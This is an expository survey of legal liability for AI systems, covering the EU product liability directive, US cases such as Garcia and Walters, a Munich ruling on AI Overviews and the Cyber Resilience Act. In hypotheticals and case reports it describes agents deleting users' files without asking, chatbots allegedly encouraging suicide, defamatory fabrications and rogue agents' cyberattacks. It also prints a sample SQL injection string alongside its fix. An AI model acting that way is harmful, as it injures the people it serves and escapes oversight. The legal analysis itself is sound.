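China's draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Easier export of open-source technology limits what either country can achieve by controlling its own closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 in June without warning and had no contractual remedy. It recommends open weights as one way to prepare for the next such order.

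The alternatives are less capable, but they are improving. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, promising to publish its weights by July 27. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, which the testers ran without their usual safeguards. If Moonshot kept to its schedule, both a British hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June and the foreign intelligence services Lutnick was worried about could have been running K3 on their own machines by August.

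## Whether an AI system is a product

If an AI model injures someone, the victim's chance of compensation may depend on whether a court regards the model as a product, because the law holds makers of products to a stricter standard than most other people and companies.

### Liability without fault

In a product liability claim, the owner of a kettle whose handle snapped has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect injured her, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The usual justification is that the manufacturer profits from the kettles, knows far more about them than she does, and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers by including it in the price.

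American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A unit has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's design, for example because a worker left out a screw. A design defect affects every unit, and a warning defect is the lack of an adequate warning about a danger. Since copies of a weights file are identical, claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings.

"Without fault" is slightly misleading for design claims, because in many states the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the engineers were careful. Other courts ask how safe an ordinary customer would expect the product to be. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, rely on this second test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

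If a court decides that an AI system is a service, the victim generally has to prove that the company was careless. That could mean reconstructing how the company chose its training data and what its testers knew. If the system is a product, a developed body of product liability law applies. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some lawyers call this law "highly punitive". The victim may also be able to sue retailers and makers of parts, which helps if the main manufacturer is bankrupt or abroad.

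### Charts and mushrooms

American courts had to distinguish products from information long before chatbots existed. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The crew's chart, made by Jeppesen, showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings that seemed to share a scale, although one covered five times the distance of the other. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit accepted that the chart was a defective product. Four years later it held Jeppesen liable for another chart, which had accurately reproduced the government's dangerous approach procedure. That decision would be of little help to a developer whose model repeats an error from its training data.

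The same court refused to extend these rulings to a book in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom hunters had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The judges compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. They worried that authors and publishers would share fewer ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful they had been. They also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the intended result.

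This line does not separate executable things from inert information. A chart is a product even though it executes nothing and a pilot has to read it and act on it. The judges seem to have cared more that pilots use charts as instruments and have little chance to question them in flight. Weights look more like the compass, since people use them almost entirely as a working part. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom is harder to classify, because it is both software that has failed and, in a loose sense, the author of bad advice.

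In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case similar to the mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

### The EU's directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products that did not mention software. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, but an AI system counts as a new product from the day an update substantially modifies it. A chatbot launched in 2025 may therefore soon come under the directive.

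The new definition of a product covers all movable items and expressly includes software. The preamble lists AI systems as an example, and under it a program is a product whether the customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or pays for it as a service. Information is not a product, and the preamble's examples of information are the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software".

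A Python script is source code that also runs, so the word "mere" probably limits the exclusion of source code to code as text. On that reading, someone who buys and runs a faulty script could sue the seller under the directive, but a programmer who learns a faulty method from a published listing could not sue its author. The preamble does not explain how to treat a file that people both read and run.

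Files that drive manufacturing machines are products too. If a company sells a file for printing a bicycle's brake lever and the lever snaps because it was designed too thin, the company may be liable for the rider's injuries. The gun files that Defense Distributed publishes could fall under this definition if someone supplied them commercially in the EU, regardless of whether American courts treat them as speech.

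The directive never mentions model weights. Combined with inference code, they form an AI system, which is software, but a weights file alone could be either software or the content of a digital file. The preamble says software can cause damage "through its execution", which fits weights much better than it fits an e-book. The distinction often will not matter, because a component can be any intangible item integrated into a product. It could matter if a user loads weights into a program whose maker never approved them. According to the preamble, the victim can then claim from the developer of the weights only if the weights are themselves a product.

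### Defects in systems that change

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Judges consider the expectations of the general public and all foreseeable uses, including some careless ones. Warnings cannot by themselves make an unsafe product safe, so small print telling users to check everything an agent does would do little to protect a company from liability.

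Judges must also consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The weights of a deployed model are usually fixed, but many agents save notes for later sessions or install new tools. If an agent's notes led it to delete folders without asking, its manufacturer could not avoid liability merely because nobody had programmed it to.

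Under the 1985 law, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive largely removes this defence while the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer is liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A provider of hosted access can change its model at any time, so it can rarely use the old defence.

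The position of open-weight developers is less certain. They can post a corrected version but cannot install it on anyone's machine, and the definition of control does not clearly distinguish posting an update from installing it. The preamble excuses manufacturers when an owner fails to install a security update they have supplied, so a developer that promptly posts a fix could argue that it is not responsible for later accidents.

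Manufacturers still have another defence if they can prove that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may limit this defence. It would not help much with prompt injection, which is well known. An attacker's part in an accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The victim would have difficulty proving a defect, because a court would have to decide how much resistance to such attacks the public is entitled to expect when current designs cannot prevent them all.

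Victims get some help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm, and the company can then try to prove otherwise. The preamble gives the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

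### Losses outside the directive

These advantages are available only to human beings and only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. The rule for data is narrower and allows compensation only if nobody used the data professionally. A freelance photographer who uses one laptop for work and for family films could claim for the laptop if a defective desk lamp set fire to it. If an agent wiped the disk instead, she could claim for the family films but not for her clients' pictures.

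The directive therefore does not cover the accounting firm's lost ledgers. The firm is a company, many of its clients probably are too, and the data was used for professional purposes. Even for private data, a victim has no material loss if she can restore it from a backup at no cost.

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability under the directive either. If an agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster, books forty hotel rooms by mistake or sells shares at the wrong price, the customer loses money without injury or property damage. Many of the likely accidents with office and shopping agents are of this kind. The directive leaves victims free to sue under contract law or for negligence, but they cannot then rely on its presumptions or its liability without fault.

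### One set of weights, three ways

Suppose a university lab trains a small model to manage files, and the model's weights have a fault. When a folder's description contains the word "old", the model tends to request that the folder be deleted without checking anything else. A retired teacher uses the model to tidy her computer and loses her only copies of twenty years of family photographs.

If the lab published the weights with no commercial purpose, and the teacher ran them in a harness that volunteers wrote, she has no claim under the directive. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Even if weights do not count as such software, the lab did not place a product on the market, because that also requires a commercial activity.

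If a company builds the same weights into an app and sells it to her, the company is liable as the manufacturer. It is responsible for every component it chose to include, even one it got for free, and the lab still owes her nothing. If the weights came from a commercial developer instead, she could claim the full amount from either business. The developer could defend itself by proving that the app's design was to blame, for example because the app suppressed a confirmation step the developer had provided.

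In the last version, a hosting company runs the model on its own servers and sells her access. Remote access makes no difference, so the company is liable if it counts as the manufacturer. It clearly does if it sells the model under its own name. A host that offers many models made by others also looks more like a manufacturer than a distributor, because it has combined the weights with inference code to make a working system. It might still claim to be a distributor, which is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible business in the EU when the victim asks.

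| How the teacher got the model | If the university lab made the weights | If a commercial developer made the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Free download | Nobody is liable | The developer, if publishing them was a commercial activity |
| Inside a company's app | The app company | The app company and the developer |
| Hosted access from another company | Probably the host | Probably the host and the developer |

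The lab itself would be in a different position if it ran the server and charged for access, or if it gave access in exchange for users' personal data and used that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

Whether published weights count as free and open-source software remains unclear. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Debian's developers could not agree on what a model's source code is. If it includes the training data, few open models qualify. Licence conditions such as Llama's also make it doubtful that users have the required freedoms. The EU's AI Act, which the same legislators adopted a few months earlier, does mention published weights when it describes open-source models. This could suggest that they meant to include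 weights in both laws, or that they chose to leave them out of this one.

The question hardly affects the university lab, which is outside the directive either way. It matters more for a company that gives away its weights and sells hosted access to the same model. Supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. Under the preamble, however, posting free and open-source software on an open repository does not place it on the market unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. The company would probably have to argue that its weights qualify as open source and that publishing them was separate from its business. The second argument looks difficult if the free version attracts paying customers.

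### The ruling in *Garcia*

American judges have no comparable statute and must rely on cases like those about the charts and the mushrooms. The best-known decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character A.I., an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the app was a service. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

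Florida's courts had never settled on a definition of "product", so Judge Conway looked at how other judges had handled intangible things. They had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. One judge had dismissed a mother's claim that a video game inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. But a Florida judge had allowed a product claim over Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. That claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

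Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. She objected to the characters' sexual conversations and statements about suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and that it gave its characters human mannerisms. In May 2025 Judge Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it conveyed. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

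Her distinction works well for a missing age check, which is ordinary software around the model. It is harder to apply to the characters' human mannerisms, which, according to the complaint, included stuttering, typing "Uhm" and insisting that they were real people. Engineers may have chosen that behaviour through training or standing instructions, which would make it design, but it reached the boy as words. Almost any complaint about a language model's content can be reframed as a complaint about the training that made the content likely. If a court accepted every such complaint, little would remain of the rule against treating ideas as products. The law professor Goldman criticised the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) and thought that the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology had flummoxed the judge.

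### Google as the maker of a part

The ruling on Google may matter more to companies that supply models to other businesses. In Florida, the maker of a part is liable if the part is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating the part into the finished product and the integration creates the defect. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the model underlying Character A.I. and contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips in Google's data centres. In August 2024 Google rehired the app's founders, who had been Google engineers, as part of a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to their company's model.

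Google argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google part in the app, but Judge Conway found the allegations sufficient for the claim to continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson told reporters that the company had not made the app "or any component part of it", and Garcia's lawyer called the decision historic.

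Judge Conway also set a limit that developers of open models are likely to cite. She wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology that Google had made public and that was similar to LaMDA, an earlier Google model. She relied on a decision about drug companies that had copied the text of a competitor's label. That comparison suits a research paper, which another company can read and imitate, but it is less convincing for a weights file, because a company that puts a downloaded file into an app is using the developer's own part.

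### After the settlement

In July 2025 Judge Conway refused to let the defendants appeal before trial (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026). The case then settled before anyone had to prove the allegations (Arnold & Porter, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, 2026). The settlement was part of a package covering cases in four states (Scenarica, *The Warning Label*), and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the product question as still open. Judge Conway answered it for claims about the app's design, but other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

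Lawyers also disagree about how much the ruling established. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) interprets it as rejecting the blanket defence that software is a service and extending the approach judges had taken to social media. The social media cases are further along. In one, Meta lost at trial and the judge refused to overturn the result, distinguishing harm caused by a platform's design features from harm caused by its content. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes Meta's prediction that an appeals court will reverse that ruling. A reversal would also weaken the reasoning in *Garcia*.

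The next important answers may come from California. In 2026 a judge grouped suits against OpenAI into the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group had twelve suits in February, according to the National Law Review. The title is only a label for cases that will proceed together and does not mean the court has found ChatGPT to be a product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the group.

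A federal court also refused in 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder and suicide that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* indicates that the dispute was about a parallel state case, so the refusal provides little support for either side on whether ChatGPT is a product. In Florida, OpenAI has asked another federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

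Plaintiffs have also applied the theory to images. A woman sued xAI after its chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit scenes. According to the National Law Review, she alleges defects in design, manufacture and warnings. She did not sue the users who typed the prompts. To accept the design claim, the court would have to identify a defect in a system that did what those users asked.

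Governments can avoid the product question by suing a company for misleading the public, which can be unlawful whether the company sells goods or services. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14 mainly allege that it made unfounded claims about safety.

### The argument that AI is a service

OpenAI's position has some support in older law. American courts have usually regarded software as a service, and the best-known modern definition of a product, from a summary of American law called the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, starts with tangible goods. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook more like a service because it connects its users, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. The provider of a hosted model also has an ongoing relationship with the customer, who never owns anything, and can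 change the model at will. Each answer is new and depends on the customer's question, much like advice from an accountant, who is not automatically liable for every mistake.

The comparison with an accountant is limited, because an accountant studies one client's affairs, while a provider runs the same weights for millions of people, none of whom can inspect them. A single fault can injure many users in the same way, and the provider can spread the cost over all of them, which is the usual reason for making manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. Florida already applies strict liability to companies that lease out defective goods, so the user's lack of ownership does not settle the question. Treating hosted access as a service and downloaded software as a product would also give providers a legal incentive to keep a dangerous model on their own servers.

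The service argument is stronger where people tailor the result to a particular customer. If a consultant spends a month configuring an agent for one hospital and gives it the wrong permissions, the consultant has done skilled work, much like the accountant. The model inside the agent could still be a product. Garcia similarly criticised the defendants' "all or nothing" approach and said the app had aspects of both a product and a service.

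### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the question nationwide. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Victims could sue over a defective design, an inadequate warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could be held liable as a developer would be.

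The bill would bring the United States closer to the EU on the status of hosted models, since a provider could no longer defend itself by calling its model a service. Victims would still have to prove the defect and the causal link. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had apparently not become law a year later. At the end of September 2026, senators of both parties were calling for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. By then their main concern was cyberattacks by rogue agents. Many of the victims would be companies that had lost money or data.

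## Outputs that people read and code that machines run

A model's output can do harm when a person believes something false in it or when a machine runs it. In cases about output that people read, courts have mostly asked whose statement it is. Who checked the output and who sold it matter more when a machine runs it.

### Google's answer about a publisher

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Above the links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from the search results. It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, then listed subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and frequent changes of name. The model had confused the publisher with other companies. The first article in its list of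 sources did not mention the publisher.

On February 2 the publisher's lawyer complained by email. Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred the lawyer to an online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same text.

The publisher and a subsidiary sought an injunction from Munich Regional Court I (2026), which had ruled on GEMA's song lyrics. On May 28, the court granted most of their request, and Google now risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. As Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, under German law a search engine that merely lists other people's pages doesn't have to act until someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A company that publishes its own statements is directly liable for them.

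The judges decided that the overview was Google's own statement. The model had generated an answer with its own headings and advice, and Google alone controlled the algorithms behind it. Most importantly, some of the claims appeared in none of the linked pages. Under the rule for search results, the publisher might have had no remedy for those claims, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

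Germany's highest civil court had ruled that search engines need not check pages in advance, partly because the internet would be unusable without them and partly because they cannot investigate strangers' claims. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an overview, because links already make the internet usable and Google could at least have compared the summary with its sources.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered with a rule from press law about people who read only the front page. Under that rule, a newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

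Part of the overview was opinion, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But the judges gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion was "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. They still held Google responsible for the words. A shop is similarly responsible for a sign it puts up, whether or not anyone there believes it.

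Four days later a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the ruling as a rival approach and warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's statement could lead providers to block too much. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) finds the two decisions compatible, which seems right. The perfume company's trademark claim depended on whether Google had used the company's brands in Google's own advertising, and each sentence of those overviews linked to a matching search result.

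Google was set to appeal against the Munich injunction, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Germany's highest civil court may consider the question sooner through a case from Hamm, where judges based a similar duty on unfair-competition law.

Comparing an overview with its sources may be harder than the judges assumed. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi that found 91% of overviews were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. If Google deleted everything its links did not support, it would delete many true statements. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone has no linked pages to check its answers against. Checking an overview only after someone complains would be a far smaller task, but the judges left open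 whether that is enough.

### A discount that did not exist

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the answer also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after the journey, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

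Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

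The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline's defence was unusually weak, but the case is still useful because the tribunal did not need to know who had built the chatbot. Air Canada had deployed it and was using it to answer questions about the airline's own fares. Schneier, a security expert, argues that a company should answer for an AI system as it would for a human employee in the same job. This works well for an airline's help desk, but it is less clear what job a general-purpose chatbot is doing when one stranger asks it about another.

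### A journalist who did not believe it

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia over a ChatGPT summary. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, the gun-rights group that had joined Defense Distributed in challenging New Jersey's law on gun files. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that accused Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters was not a party to the lawsuit.

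Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on May 19, 2025, giving three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The most important was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the accusation as fact. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people can reasonably understand it as describing actual facts (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he was sure the accusation was false (Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

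Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents falsehoods about people. According to the ABA Journal, Judge Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake. She also accepted expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce errors. Finally, she found that Walters had no recoverable damages.

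The Georgia and Munich courts decided different questions, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Judge Cason considered one sceptical reader who had seen several warnings, whereas the German judges imagined an ordinary user looking at a page with no warning in the text. Walters sought damages, so he had to prove fault. The publisher wanted Google to stop, and the Munich court noted that an injunction of that kind does not depend on fault (LG München I, 2026). Walters might have got further in Georgia if an employer had read the same summary about him and believed it.

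A Delaware case will test what happens when a company has received repeated complaints. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 false outputs from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including an invented criminal record and accusations of sexual assault. He had complained publicly since December 2023. A Google employee contacted him about the problem, then wrote the following February that she had been unable to help and had resigned.

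On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a defamation suit over statements by Google's chatbot. She applied ordinary defamation law but took no position on whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can. Starbuck needs to show that other people received the statements. He cited two people who had asked him about them, and 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from Google's chatbot. Google objected that he should not rely on a chatbot he was suing for making things up. The objection is fair, but at that stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably succeed.

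If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he will also have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility that they were. His complaints to Google should help him do so, whereas Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

American internet companies often avoid such suits through Section 230, a 1996 law that protects them from liability for information that someone else provides. Germany's search-engine rule similarly depends on who provided the information. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, takes the view that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content. The hard cases will be summaries that stay close to their sources, because a chatbot that repeats a newspaper's false accusation almost word for word is at least partly passing on someone else's information.

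### Whether anyone is speaking

AI companies in the United States can also argue that the First Amendment protects outputs as speech. When Character Technologies did so in *Garcia*, Judge Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*). She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but left open whether outputs are speech, and the case settled before she returned to that question.

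Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a platform's use of AI to remove posts always expresses a human choice. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that Barrett's opinion concerned the editing of other people's posts, while a chatbot produces new words for its users. It argues that the better precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that video games are speech even though players affect what happens. In that case, Justice Antonin Scalia compared video games to children's books that let readers choose which page to turn to.

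The comparison with those books is imperfect because an author wrote every page a child could turn to, whereas nobody had written the chatbot's replies to Sewell Setzer before he received them.

The free-speech organisation FIRE asked Judge Conway to allow an immediate appeal in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It treats AI as a tool and argues that expression made with it deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. Mark and Scher similarly expect courts to protect what people create with language models but not to give the models speech rights of their own. FIRE's argument is persuasive when a campaigner uses ChatGPT to draft a leaflet and hands it out, because the leaflet is the campaigner's speech regardless of who or what suggested the wording. But a user who only reads a chatbot's replies has not expressed anything through them.

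The law professor Peter Salib makes the fullest argument against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that an output is protected speech only if someone with First Amendment rights communicates through it, and that the model, its developer and its user all fail this test. In his view, a model has no such rights. The developer has built a system that can produce almost any output, so it does not convey a particular message through the answer to a particular prompt. The reply is not the user's speech either, though a user who publishes it may adopt it as their own.

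His claim about developers is strongest when a model gives an unexpected answer to an unusual question. It is weaker when a company has trained the model to respond in a particular way, such as urging people to vote or refusing to praise a dictator, because the company has then chosen the message, if not the exact words.

Listeners' rights offer another way to protect outputs. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that without protection the government could ban chatbot outputs that recognise more than two genders. The danger is real, although *Sorrell* suggests that a court could strike down such a ban for targeting a viewpoint even if the court treated the output as a commodity. A right to receive outputs would be most useful against a viewpoint-neutral rule that keeps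 people from information, such as a ban on medical answers.

Even if the companies fully won the argument that chatbot outputs are speech, most lawsuits would continue. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, says in the same article that speech can also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. Defamation is speech too. Volokh is more worried about leaving such judgments to juries. He notes that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that most great literature is emotionally manipulative. But Shakespeare wrote for a general audience, while the chatbot was replying to one boy, Setzer, after months of private conversation. A court could treat those replies as speech and still ask whether the company should have designed the app to stop them.

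### One line of code, from suggestion to sale

Suppose a company makes appointment software for hairdressers, who install it on a computer in the salon. One of its programmers asks a coding assistant for a function that finds a customer's bookings by surname. The assistant suggests this line:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = '" + name + "'")
```

The line inserts whatever someone types into the search box into a command for the database, which works for Smith. But if someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. This is true of every row, so the database returns every customer's bookings. Programmers call this SQL injection. They can prevent it by sending the command and the name separately:

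```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?", (name,))
```

The database then treats the name only as data, however odd it looks.

While the suggestion is on the screen, it is text for a person to read. A student who asked the same question might never run the code but learn a bad habit from it. For now, the line has no manufacturer and resembles the "mere source code" that the EU's product liability directive excludes. The assistant is software, so the directive treats it as a product and its provider as the manufacturer.

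The programmer then tests the line with the names Smith and Jones, gets the right bookings and accepts it. If she had tried O'Brien, the apostrophe would have caused an error that might have led her to the flaw. How much her review protects anyone depends on her skill and on how many lines she is approving. Once she accepts the line, the company is in much the same position as if she had typed it herself. Under the directive, the company may already count as the program's manufacturer because it is developing the program, but it has a defence against liability as long as it has neither put the program on the market nor started using it in its business.

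The company might instead let a coding agent write and test changes, then install them on the company's booking server overnight. Nobody reads the code before it runs, so the relevant human decision is the earlier one about what the agent could do without approval. The directive also counts a company that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer, so this company could be liable for any harm the directive covers. Separately, it may have to answer to customers for careless handling of their data. The agent's provider is also more exposed to liability because it can no longer point to a programmer who accepted the suggestion, though it could still blame the company for switching off the approval step.

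When the company sells the software to salons, it can be liable as the manufacturer of the whole program, including a line that none of its staff wrote or read. Whether the AI provider could also be liable as the maker of a component is unsettled. The provider could be compared to a drill maker, which is not responsible for every cabinet built with its drills, except that the assistant's line becomes part of the finished product. Garcia's claim against Google as a component maker gives little guidance here, because it concerned a model running inside the finished app rather than code that a model wrote beforehand.

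The directive does not cover privacy breaches on their own, so customers whose bookings leaked would usually have to seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation.

### How often models write insecure code

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested for flaws like this one in *BaxBench*. They asked language models to write the server side of small web applications, combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks for a total of 392 tasks. They ran each program to see whether it worked, then attacked it. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the original tests, produced a correct program for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs.

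This design is more informative than scanning code for suspicious patterns, because a successful attack proves that the flaw can be exploited. A quick review can miss such flaws because the insecure programs still passed tests of whether they worked, just as the surname search worked for Smith.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents 200 larger jobs, each a request for a new feature in a real open-source project. An agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. The researchers chose requests that human programmers had once implemented insecurely, so the secure share would probably be higher in ordinary work. Much more capable models have since replaced those in both studies, and the rates may be quite different for code that a model writes in December 2026. Even so, a reviewer who checks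 only whether a program works can miss security flaws.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices regardless of whether anyone has suffered harm. A manufacturer is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether a person or a model wrote the code. The manufacturer of the salon software is therefore the company that sells it, not the provider of the coding assistant, and that company is responsible for the surname search.

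Before selling the software, the company has to assess the security risks, design the software to limit them, take care when using other people's components and make sure the product contains no known exploitable vulnerabilities. It also needs technical documentation, a declaration that the product meets the requirements and the CE mark. After the sale, it has to fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. For the most serious breaches, authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

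The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024, but its duties start in stages. The rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since June 11, 2026. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe security incidents, including those affecting older products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027. So if attackers exploited the surname search today, the company would have to report it, but the Act would not yet have barred it from selling the software with that flaw.

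The Act also requires a list of the product's main software components. The list would include the database library but would not normally show that a model wrote the line of code that queries it. Leaving this out is reasonable if the aim is secure products, since a human programmer can write the same bad line. But it makes a flaw that one model has repeated in hundreds of products harder to trace.

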